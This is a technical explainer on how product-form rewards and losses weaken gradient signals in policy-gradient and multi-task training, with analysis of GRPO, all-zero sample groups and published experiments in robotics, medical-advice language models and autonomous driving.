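Multiplying scores into the reward starves training even with a policy gradient method, which never differentiates the reward. The method still follows the gradient of the average reward, which is the product of the factors' averages if the factors vary independently. Sampling adds a second problem, because a method that learns by comparing trials learns nothing when they all score zero.

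### Why the reward needs no derivative

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces outcome y, and R(y) the reward for that outcome. The average reward J is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible outcomes. Changing the parameters changes how likely each outcome is but not the reward it earns, so

∇J = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y)

The second step uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π. The result is the average of R × ∇log π, which policy gradient methods estimate from trials. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives it in the same way.

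The probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero. Subtracting the same baseline b from every reward R therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. The difference R − b is called the trial's advantage. If b is the average reward, the average gradient is the covariance between the reward and ∇log π, so it is zero when every trial earns the same reward, whether that reward is 0 or 1.

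### The product rule for pass rates

Suppose that a trial earns 1 if it meets all n criteria and 0 otherwise. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, define the reward for a set of language-model tasks in this way, as a product of zeros and ones, and warn that it is "exponentially sparse". If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other criteria, the average reward and its slopes are

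J = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

∂J/∂pᵢ = Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is the product of every probability except pᵢ

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the same formula for criteria that must all be met at once. The policy gradient is therefore the gradient of an ordinary product objective, with pass rates in place of scores. The same is true of graded factors that vary independently, with each factor's average replacing its pass rate.

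The multiplier Mᵢ is the share of trials that meet every criterion other than i. Meeting criterion i raises the reward only in those trials. With five criteria at 0.5, each multiplier is 0.0625, so raising one pass rate from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.006 to the average reward. An equally weighted sum would add 0.02. If one of the five criteria passes only 1% of the time, the multipliers for the other four fall to 0.00125, while the weak criterion's own multiplier stays at 0.0625.

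The weak criterion may still improve slowly, because its pass rate, like a sigmoid score, usually has only a small slope near zero.

### Correlated criteria

Criteria often pass or fail together, and then the average reward is no longer the product of the pass rates. With n criteria, it can't exceed the lowest pass rate, and it can't fall below zero or the sum of the pass rates minus (n − 1), whichever is larger. For five criteria, each with a pass rate of 0.5, the average reward can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, whereas it would be about 0.031 if the criteria were independent.

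Correlation also changes how much a single improvement raises the reward. Suppose training turns some randomly chosen failures on criterion i into passes and changes nothing else. The reward rises only in trials that meet all the other criteria, so the slope is the probability that the others pass when criterion i fails. If the criteria are independent, that probability is Mᵢ.

If two criteria each pass half the time and always pass or fail together, the policy succeeds in 50% of trials, compared with 25% if they were independent. But fixing one criterion alone doesn't raise the success rate, because the other still fails in the same trials. The policy has to improve the skill they share, and each percentage point gained on that skill adds one percentage point to the success rate.

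Conflicting criteria have the opposite effect. Suppose that a language model's answers are complete half the time and brief half the time, but both in only 1% of trials. Then 98% of the answers that are too long are complete, so shortening them without losing content would almost always earn the reward. But policy-gradient training has to find that change from the 1% of trials that already succeed.

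### How many trials it takes to see progress

The multipliers describe averages over infinitely many trials, but a training step usually samples only a few per question. If five independent criteria each have a 0.5 chance of passing, all five pass in 3.1% of trials. A group of eight trials then has a 1 − 0.969⁸, or about 22%, chance of at least one success, so every trial scores zero in about 78% of groups.

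| Pass rates of five independent criteria | All five pass | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 3.1% | 22% |
| All at 0.7 | 17% | 77% |
| All at 0.9 | 59% | 99.9% |
| Four at 0.5, one at 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.01 | 0.66% | 5% |

Trials in an all-zero group can still differ in how many criteria they meet. When all five criteria are at 0.5, such a group contains on average 1.3 trials that meet four criteria, and these receive the same zero reward as a trial that meets none. In the last two rows of the table, four criteria improve from 0.5 to 0.9, yet 95% of groups still receive only zero rewards.

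Successful trials give a noisy estimate of the gradient. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) considers rewards that are nonzero in only a fraction P of trials. In any direction in parameter space, the average of the single-trial slope estimates is at most √P times their typical size. Determining even the sign of the slope therefore takes on the order of 1/P trials. Each criterion at 0.5 doubles 1/P, so it is 32 for five criteria and 1,024 for ten.

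*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video models on puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its results fit this pattern. The reward worked on mazes, which the model already solved fairly often before training. It gave little useful signal on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FlowFree, a path-drawing puzzle, where the initial success rate was close to zero.

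### Comparing trials within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, samples a group of answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage from the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces the method to the DeepSeekMath paper. Dividing by the standard deviation removes one form of starvation. If a factor equals 0.01 in every answer of a group, it makes the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation a hundred times smaller, so the advantages don't change. The other factors keep their full signal, whereas under plain gradient ascent they would keep 1% of it.

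Two conditions limit this benefit. Software adds a small constant ε to prevent division by zero, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a formula that adds it to the variance before taking the square root. If ε is 10⁻⁸, rewards with a standard deviation of 0.00001 produce advantages about a tenth of their normal size. The low factor must also be nearly constant within the group. If it ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 while another factor ranges only from 0.5 to 0.9, the low factor almost entirely determines how the answers rank.

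Rescaling cannot help an all-zero group, because its advantages are all zero. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only the KL term still acts on such a group. That term penalizes drift from a reference model and carries no information about the reward.

For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how strongly a group affects training. If k of G answers succeed, the update is

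σ × (average ∇log π of the successes − average ∇log π of the failures), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 with one success in eight answers and 0.5 with an even split. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by σ, multiplies the same difference by σ², which is 0.11 and 0.25 in those two cases. Dividing by σ therefore raises the weight of a group with one success from less than half that of an evenly split group to two-thirds.

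With very large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √P instead of the success rate P. When P is small, this is close to 2√P, so for a product of pass/fail criteria, GRPO is in effect maximizing the square root of the product. Like the geometric mean, the square root increases all the slopes by the same factor, so a criterion with a pass rate of 0.01 still dominates the direction of training.

Small groups lose much of that enlargement. Bay and Yearick calculate that groups of eight give only 54% of the large-group gradient for a question with a 5% success rate. About two-thirds of those groups contain no success. As success becomes rarer, the average update shrinks in proportion to P, because dividing by the standard deviation strengthens only the groups that contain a success.

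### Razin's bound on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that a narrow spread of rewards forces the gradient to be small. Let V be the average reward on one input, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model earns on it. Then

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

Here ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient, L is the length of the output in tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The covariance form of the gradient gives a slightly tighter limit. The length of ∇log π is at most √2 × Lγ for any output, so the length of the gradient is at most √2 × Lγσ, and σ is smaller than σ^(2/3) when σ is below 1.

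The bound applies to products even when their factors are not independent. If one factor stays at 0.01 and the others lie between 0 and 1, every reward lies between 0 and 0.01, so the standard deviation σ is at most 0.005. The bound depends on σ and not on the average reward, so a model that earns 0.5 on every trial has an expected gradient of zero, just like a model that earns 0 on every trial.

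Razin and colleagues looked for such inputs in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. They sampled ten outputs for each input and measured the spread of the rewards. Three of the datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen) contained a considerable number of inputs with almost no spread and a reward that could still improve. The untrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its outputs all earned roughly the same low reward.

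Reinforcement learning changed average reward less on inputs whose sampled rewards initially had little spread. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 under supervised training, in which the model copies worked examples. On IMDB, where few inputs had both a small spread and a low reward, both correlations were 0.72. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning did worse relative to supervised training on datasets where more inputs had little spread.

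These comparisons can't distinguish a small gradient from a noisy estimate of it. Razin and colleagues therefore ran tests on classification tasks with few enough possible answers to calculate the gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its guesses over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among those the model had learned to guess. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. Sampling more trials would therefore not have solved the problem by itself.

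For a simplified linear model, they also prove bounds on the length of the delay. Reinforcement learning needs time at least on the order of 1/σ², while supervised training needs at most on the order of ln(1/σ). If σ is 0.01, those expressions are 10,000 and about 5. For a pass/fail reward with a small success rate P, σ² is proportional to P, so halving the success rate doubles the lower bound for reinforcement learning.

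On NarrativeQA, standard reinforcement learning ended with an average training reward of 0.10. Larger step sizes, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did worse, ending between 0.01 and 0.08, but a warm start on worked examples helped. All these runs used Adam, which rescales the combined gradient of a batch of inputs, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing next to the others in its batch. None of the rewards was a product of separate criteria, but the theorem depends only on the spread of the rewards.

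### How often groups carry no signal

If a question has success rate p and its trials are independent, a group of G trials is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% would be unanimous. Groups of 64 would lower the share to 17%. The model had solved 11% of the problems either never or every time, and if its true success rates on those were exactly 0 or 1, no group size would help.

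Other work finds higher shares during training. In a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found unanimous rewards in 59% of 16,882 steps, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. The share can rise even when training is going well, because a model that masters more questions produces more groups in which every answer is right. For a product reward, the harmful groups are those in which every reward is zero.

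*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) separately tracked the share of problems on which every answer was wrong. Across training checkpoints, the model's relative performance was worse when this share was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. Some of that correlation is inevitable, since a weaker model gets more problems entirely wrong whether or not the missing gradient holds it back.

Nie and colleagues compared the measured share of unanimous groups with a prediction that treats all questions as equally hard. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. With groups of four and an average success rate of 25%, the predicted share is 32%. In 800 groups logged from one run, the actual share was 69% (55% all wrong and 14.5% all right).

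The prediction is too low because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that 12.5% of groups of four will be unanimous, but every group is. Nie and colleagues prove that such differences can only raise the share of unanimous groups. The 22% in the example of five criteria is therefore an upper limit for an overall success rate of 3.1%. Fewer groups contain a success if the successes come mostly from a few easy questions.

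For groups of two trials, Nie and colleagues report that 90% were unanimous, against a prediction of 56%. The 90% is probably too high. They give success rates of 0 for 57.5% of the questions and 1 for 22.5%, so the total is 90% only if nearly all the remaining questions have success rates near 0.5. Rates estimated from two trials would produce this pattern, because they can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the rates were estimated this way, 80% of the pairs were unanimous, which is still well above the prediction.

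### Replacing the group average with a fixed baseline

Nie and colleagues propose giving every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other rewards in the group. This is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from each reward and doubling the result. When every answer in a group is wrong, training now lowers the probability of those answers. Averaged over many such groups, this shifts probability towards right answers if the model has some chance of producing one.

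After 200 training steps with groups of four, the fixed baseline reached 73.8% accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over seven runs. Standard training with group-based advantages reached 28.4%, compared with 25.5% for the untrained model. The worst run with the fixed baseline scored 64.6%, more than double the best standard run's 30.6%.

The gain in mathematical ability was probably much smaller than 45 points. In a second test, Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 GSM8K questions. The model averaged 81.4% untrained, 85.3% after standard training and 93.2% after training with the fixed baseline. The untrained model scored only 25.5% in the main test, probably because it lost many answers to format or length limits. Much of the improvement in that test may therefore have come from learning to finish answers in the form that the checker accepts.

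Larger groups removed most of the difference. With groups of eight, standard training reached 81.7% and the fixed baseline 85.8%, although these runs also used somewhat different training settings. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the fixed baseline did slightly worse than standard training with groups of eight, at 29.3% against 32.3%, and its three runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-2B, stayed at 17.4% after training with the fixed baseline.

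Another approach, dynamic sampling, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until enough groups are mixed. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, it improved the hardest questions fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. It can't help with a question if every new group is also all wrong.

Neither method restores the gradient that the other factors lose when one factor is near zero. A baseline doesn't change the direction of the average gradient, so with the fixed baseline, the slope along each pass rate is still proportional to the product of the others. In a group where every answer scores zero, an answer that meets four of five criteria gets the same advantage of −1 as one that meets none.

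## What experiments with product rewards have found

Policies usually train successfully on product rewards in published experiments, but few of those rewards are just products of scores that start near zero. Designers tend to add a constant to each factor, multiply only some of the scores, or start from a policy that already meets most of the requirements. An experimenter could measure starvation directly by holding one factor near zero and comparing how fast the others improve under a product and under a sum. Most studies instead train policies on each reward and compare the finished policies. These comparisons show the benefit of multiplying, but they can't separate starvation from other causes of slow or failed training.

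### Robot control

Mysore and colleagues ran an early test on four standard simulated tasks in 2020, alongside their work on the drone controller. In Half Cheetah and Ant, a legged robot learns to run forward. In Pendulum, the policy learns to balance a rod upright, and in Acrobot it learns to raise two jointed arms. They trained policies with three common reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC), some on a sum of scores and others on a product, and measured every policy by both formulas. This gave 24 comparisons between sum training and product training.

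These experiments used a geometric mean with a small constant added to each score, so that one zero would not make the whole reward zero regardless of the other scores. With a constant of 0.01, for example, scores of 0, 1 and 1 give 0.22 instead of 0. The results may therefore not apply to a plain product, which is zero whenever any score is zero.

Product training gave more consistent results. The standard deviation between training runs was lower in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and less than half as large in 13 of those. The product-trained policies had the higher average in 9 of 12 cases when scored by the product formula, and in 6 of 12 when scored by the sum formula, which the other policies had been trained on. The table gives the averages and standard deviations by the product formula for two of the tasks.

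| Task | Algorithm | Trained on the sum | Trained on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | DDPG | 766 ± 29 | 785 ± 3 |
| Ant | PPO | 303 ± 302 | 563 ± 26 |
| Ant | SAC | 743 ± 39 | 197 ± 6 |
| Acrobot | DDPG | 36 ± 33 | 154 ± 31 |
| Acrobot | PPO | 22 ± 8 | 101 ± 18 |
| Acrobot | SAC | 31 ± 2 | 180 ± 5 |

SAC failed on Ant when trained with the product reward. Its policies got stuck in poor behaviour early in training and averaged −138 when scored by the sum formula, compared with 1,300 for SAC policies trained with the sum reward. Both comparisons still count among the 19 with less variation because the runs all failed in much the same way.

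To find the cause, Mysore and colleagues trained SAC on the progress score alone, and it failed again. They concluded that the problem was how that score represented progress, not multiplication. The test shows that SAC could fail without multiplication, but it doesn't rule out starvation in the original runs. A progress score that SAC couldn't raise would act like a flat factor. If it stayed low, it would also weaken the signal for saving electricity and keeping the joints away from their limits. Determining whether this happened would require a record of the separate scores during training.

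Training on a sum can also stall. On Ant, two-thirds of PPO's sum-trained policies got stuck in similarly poor behaviour. On Half Cheetah, PPO and DDPG scored higher on the sum formula when they trained on it, but they did so by running faster while using more electricity and pushing more joints to their limits. On Pendulum, some sum-trained policies balanced the rod without reducing the penalties for speed and torque.

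Acrobot offers the fairest comparison because its sum and product rewards combined the same scores on the same scale without weights. On the other three tasks, the sum kept its original hand-tuned terms while the product used rescaled ones, so the rewards differed in more than how they combined their terms. On Acrobot, product training gave the higher average for all three algorithms, whether policies were scored by the sum or the product. Mysore and colleagues found that the sum-trained policies had settled into local optima, where no small change improves the reward. If starvation slowed the product-trained policies at all, it harmed them less than the local optima harmed the sum-trained ones.

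The drone results are more striking but harder to interpret. Every policy trained on the product reward could fly the real aircraft, and training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. In flight, the motors drew 5.9 amps on average, compared with 22.9 for the one usable policy from the earlier system. But Mysore and colleagues had also changed the information the policy received and the commands it practised on, so the improvements can't be attributed to multiplication alone.

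In later work on character animation, *SkillMimic* (2024) trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements that involve objects, such as handling a basketball. When the reward terms were added instead of multiplied, training favoured the body's movements over its interaction with the object. The multiplied reward did considerably better on measures of that interaction. This comparison again covers only final results, so it doesn't show how long training with the product took to start improving every part of the task.

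Unequal signals can be useful. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies a score for the position of a robot's base by a score for the pose of its arm, so that the robot learns to approach a target before reaching for it.

### Language models

A 2026 experiment on medical advice comes closer to changing only how the scores combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from rubrics, which are checklists of typically 20 to 30 criteria for a good answer. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the usual reward is a weighted sum of those judgments. The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five sets called dimensions. It multiplies the judgments within each dimension, so that a dimension counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and then takes a weighted sum across dimensions.

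One question in the training data came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric had 32 criteria, which ProRubric sorted into four dimensions: recognising an emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the expected tests and communicating clearly. Each dimension has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads a rewritten description of the whole dimension and gives a single verdict, so no program multiplies separate scores.

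The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using groups of eight answers, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model judged both, and its agreement with physicians was nearly as high as the average physician's.

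| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

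Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric recovered 38% of that loss and reached higher coverage. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the sum-trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric-trained model met both with about half as many characters.

Neither long answers nor poorly chosen weights explain the sum-trained model's drop in appropriateness. Halving the maximum answer length made its answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicate and formatting criteria left appropriateness at 25.3.

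In the paper's explanation, starvation is an advantage. When the reward is a sum, a correct judgement about how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce, so training drifts towards easy additions. When the reward is a product, adding one fact to a dimension that is otherwise inadequate earns almost nothing, while adding the last missing piece earns the dimension's full weight.

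A test before training supports this account. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. When the same criteria were grouped without changing their wording, the edit lowered the reward by 0.3 points, less than the change of about one point from paraphrasing an answer. Withholding this credit may be reasonable for an unexplained medical term, which may be worthless to a patient, but a partly correct answer can be a step towards a complete one, and a product gives equally little credit for both.

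The experiment doesn't show that multiplication is the best way to withhold credit. ProRubric did about as well with four levels of partial credit for each dimension. A reward without any multiplication, in which the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10, also matched ProRubric. In all these rewards, no criterion earns credit on its own. Appropriateness also rose from 26.0 to 34.2 when the ordinary sum included one more criterion, which asked for a focused answer that suits the user. That criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness measure checks, so the comparison favours it.

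The version with a single dimension provides evidence about sparse rewards, because an answer must satisfy the whole checklist to earn anything. In 63% to 66% of its sampled groups, every answer received the same reward, which gave GRPO no signal. This figure doesn't separate groups in which every answer failed from groups in which every answer passed. Coverage ended 1.5 points lower than with several dimensions, which is consistent with a weaker learning signal, according to the paper. But the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, and appropriateness did not fall. Losing so many usable groups therefore did little visible damage over 300 training steps.

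The order in which the model completed the dimensions also doesn't clearly show gradient starvation. If a product starves the criteria in badly incomplete dimensions, training should finish the nearly complete ones first. That happened in every run with the product, but it also happened with the weighted sum, where the criteria earn credit separately. Dimensions with only one unmet criterion may simply be easier to finish.

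ProRubric slowed the loss of appropriateness but didn't stop it. In a repeat of the experiment, the sum-trained model's appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. The ProRubric-trained model still scored 50.3 at that point but ended at 35.3. Because ProRubric still adds the dimensions together, a longer answer can earn credit on more of them, and the ProRubric-trained model's answers grew to more than three times the length of the untrained model's.

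ProRubric also outperformed the sum on the larger Qwen3-8B, with appropriateness scores of 45.8 and 29.5, though both were below the 62.5 measured before training. On scientific questions, grouping the original criteria helped little, and most of the benefit came from also rewriting them. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the 4B model scored 61.1 with ProRubric and 62.9 with the sum. The ProRubric-trained model sometimes left out niche topics that the sum-trained model listed, and such isolated pieces of information are part of what the user wants on that test.

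### Driving

Driving researchers often train on a score that multiplies some requirements and averages the rest. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a car's planned path for the next four seconds, simulates the car following it through recorded traffic and computes a PDM score (Predictive Driver Model score). *Vault* (2026) gives the formula for a single scene, which in words is

PDM score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

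All five scores lie between 0 and 1, with higher values for better driving. The collision score drops if the car is at fault in a crash, and the road score drops to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. The time-to-collision score depends on whether the car keeps a safe margin from other vehicles. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Score Becomes the Target* that hitting a static object still earns a collision score of 0.5.

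A plan that scores 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else has a PDM score of 0.92, and the slope with respect to progress is 5/12, or 0.42. If the car hits a traffic cone, the PDM score and the slope both halve. If it leaves the road, both are zero, and improving progress or comfort doesn't raise the score. The road score is zero whether the plan leaves the road by one metre or ten, so it is flat too. A policy gradient method then has to sample a path that stays on the road before it can learn to prefer such paths.

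In *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate recorded human driving, then trained it on the PDM score using GRPO with 16 sampled paths per scene. The average PDM score rose from 86.4 to 90.3 out of 100.

Imitation keeps starvation rare in this setting. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues' policy averaged about 98% on the collision score and 95% on the road score. If the two vary independently, their product averages 0.93, so the progress term keeps 93% of the signal it would have without the multiplication. But the policy nearly always fails in a minority of scenes. Zhang and colleagues found that all five sampled paths scored zero in 658 scenes, about 5% of the evaluation set.

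After ordinary GRPO training, the policy scored above zero in 367 of the 658 scenes. These scenes belong to the evaluation set, so any improvement from training must have come from other scenes. Some may also have succeeded by chance, since a scene that fails five times can succeed on the sixth attempt without any training. The result therefore doesn't show that GRPO overcame starvation in these scenes, but it does show that an all-zero group need not leave a policy stuck permanently, as long as related scenes still provide a signal.

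Zhang and colleagues also built AMPT, a method that gives all-zero groups a training signal. When every sampled path is unsafe, it ranks the failures by severity and adds some supervised training towards a known safe path. AMPT recovered 440 of the 658 scenes, 73 more than ordinary GRPO. But it also uses extra example paths, a different rule for rewarding safe paths and three further rounds of refinement. With only the reward rule and the safe-path training, the same starting policy reached a PDM score of 91.0, compared with 90.3 for ordinary GRPO. Even this smaller gain combines the effects of treating all-zero groups differently and changing how credit is assigned in mixed groups.

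A higher starting score did not guarantee a better result after training. Adding example paths, chosen because they scored well, raised the imitation policy's score from 86.4 to as much as 87.5. GRPO then lowered the scores of these policies to between 85.8 and 86.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to added examples that were far from anything the original policy would produce, where small errors can make a path unsafe. Starvation alone can't explain the decline, since a missing gradient would leave a policy unchanged.

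In *MTDrive*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) based 80% of the reward on the PDM score and the rest on correct output format. Their model proposes a path, receives a description of its faults and revises it over up to six turns. The model scored 88.1 after supervised training, and GRPO raised this to 94.2. Most of the gain came from progress, which rose from 81.8 to 92.0, while the road score rose only from 95.5 to 96.0. This matches the derivative's prediction that averaged scores, such as progress, receive almost their full signal when the multiplied factors are already high.

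Giving each turn its own reward raised the PDM score further, to 96.2. Li and colleagues describe this as a remedy for sparse rewards, but the sparsity came from giving a whole conversation one reward, not from multiplying the scores. These results relied on perfect information about how other road users would move. When the system had to predict those movements, the final score was 91.1.

Multiplication protects only the requirements included in the product. The original PDM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues shifted planned paths sideways into the wrong lane while keeping the other scores nearly the same. In 42 matched pairs, the altered paths covered almost nine metres in the wrong direction on average, yet the PDM score barely changed. During training, reinforcement learning raised the PDM score of the planner ReCogDrive-2B from 86.3 to 90.5,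 while its compliance with the driving direction fell from 98.0% to 96.7%. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so the decline isn't inevitable. The second version of NAVSIM adds scores for driving direction and obeying traffic lights as factors in the product.

Comfort is part of the formula, but planners failed it in only 0.14% of the evaluations by Zhu and colleagues. Because the comfort score is almost always 1, it gives no signal for smoother driving. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's planned paths changed heading far more erratically, with little effect on the comfort score.

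*HAD* (2026) rewards each driving measure separately, on the grounds that a single combined reward is too coarse and can hinder training. That objection applies to sums as well as products, so it is not evidence of gradient starvation in particular.

*DriveZero* (2026) uses a product for only part of its reward. It multiplies six driving-quality scores, including comfort and distance from the kerb, and adds the result to separate rewards for reaching the goal and for serious events. The product is worth at most 1/110 per time step, so 55 perfect steps earn as much as reaching the goal. If any of the six scores is zero, the product is zero, but the policy can still learn from the separate rewards. DriveZero also splits the reward into eight components to train its critic, the network that predicts future rewards. This may help the critic's predictions, but because the components always add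 up to the original reward, it doesn't restore the credit that the other quality scores lose when one is zero.

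## Products of losses, where the zero factor is the solved one

A loss measures error, so a zero factor in a product of losses means that a task is solved rather than failed. If a designer multiplies the losses of several tasks and minimises the result, one solved task brings the product to zero and removes the training signal for the unsolved tasks. These products appear in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, such as naming the objects in an image and estimating how far away they are.

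### The gradient and its indifference to units

Suppose that a network has n tasks with positive losses L₁ to Lₙ, and let G be their geometric mean. As with scores, the slope of G along each loss is G/(n × Lᵢ), so the chain rule gives

∇G = (G/n) × (∇L₁/L₁ + ∇L₂/L₂ + … + ∇Lₙ/Lₙ)

As in a product of scores, the units of each factor don't affect the direction of training. Measuring distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both the average distance error and its gradient by 100, so the ratio ∇L/L stays the same. In a sum, the same change would make the distance task count 100 times as much. For this reason, the review *When Multi-Task Learning Meets Partial Supervision* (2023) calls the geometric mean an easy way to balance tasks.

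Losses that are treated equally can still influence the network unequally, however. *D2ML* (2026), which trains models for drug screening, adds three losses after multiplying each by G/L, using values from the previous pass through the data. With up-to-date values, this would give three times the gradient of the geometric mean, G. The weighting reduced the largest loss's share of the total from 82.2% to 33.8%, close to an equal third. But before the weighting, that loss had supplied only 14.5% of the summed gradient lengths in the shared layers. Reducing its weight because its value was large would, other things being equal, further reduce its already small influence.

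### When one loss approaches zero

Take two tasks with losses of 0.0001 and 1.

| Objective | Value | Slope along the loss of 0.0001 | Slope along the loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |

The geometric mean's slope is 10,000 times as large for the nearly solved task's loss as for the unsolved task's. Halving the first loss from 0.0001 to 0.00005 lowers the mean by the same amount as halving the second from 1 to 0.5. A product of losses is therefore steepest in the factor that needs the least work, whereas a product of scores is steepest in the factor that needs the most.

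If the first loss reaches zero, the geometric mean falls to its minimum of zero, whatever the second loss is. A network that solves one task and fails all the others therefore minimises the objective. Under the plain product, training also stops there, because a smooth loss, like a smooth score, normally has zero gradient where it equals zero.

Under the geometric mean, the second loss can keep improving after the first is solved, but slowly. If the first loss is a squared error x² and the second is L₂, the geometric mean is |x| × √L₂, and its slope along x has size √L₂ however small x becomes. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η therefore jumps back and forth across zero, with |x| averaging η√L₂/2, so the slope along L₂ averages η/4. With a step size of 0.01, that is 0.0025, compared with 0.5 under the average of the losses, so a second task with its own parameters improves 200 times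 more slowly.

The problem is milder when a loss never reaches zero. Noise in the data often leaves some error that no network can remove. Suppose that the first loss can't fall below 0.2. At that minimum its gradient is zero, so its term drops out of the objective's gradient, and the second loss alone sets the direction. If the second loss is 1, the objective's slope with respect to it is 0.22, a little under half the slope under the average. Cross-entropy also stays above zero in practice, but it can come very close, especially when a large network memorises a small training set.

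### MultiNet++

In *MultiNet++*, Chennupati, Sistu and colleagues (2019) minimised the geometric mean, a method they called the Geometric Loss Strategy (GLS). Their network analyses street scenes for automated driving. Shared layers process the image, and separate output layers assign each pixel to a category (segmentation), estimate its distance (depth) and mark whether it belongs to a moving object (motion). The table gives accuracy in percent after training on KITTI (200 images) and Cityscapes (2,975 images). Uncertainty weighting sets each task's weight from an estimate of its noise, and dynamic weight averaging sets it from how the task's loss has been changing.

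| Training method | KITTI: segmentation | Depth | Motion | Cityscapes: segmentation | Depth | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network per task | 81.7 | 75.9 | 98.5 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 98.7 |
| Equal weights | 77.1 | 76.2 | 97.8 | 72.7 | 61.0 | 98.2 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 78.9 | 75.7 | 98.0 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 98.6 |
| Dynamic weight averaging | 80.1 | 74.5 | 97.8 | 78.1 | 59.3 | 98.5 |
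| GLS | 82.2 | 76.5 | 97.9 | 77.4 | 61.6 | 98.7 |

On SYNTHIA, a computer-generated dataset with 888 training images and no motion labels, GLS raised the segmentation score from 63.5% under equal weights to 86.9%, and the depth score from 71.8% to 73.6%. The full MultiNet++ network also uses the previous video frame, so its figures, some of which are higher, don't measure the effect of the loss alone.

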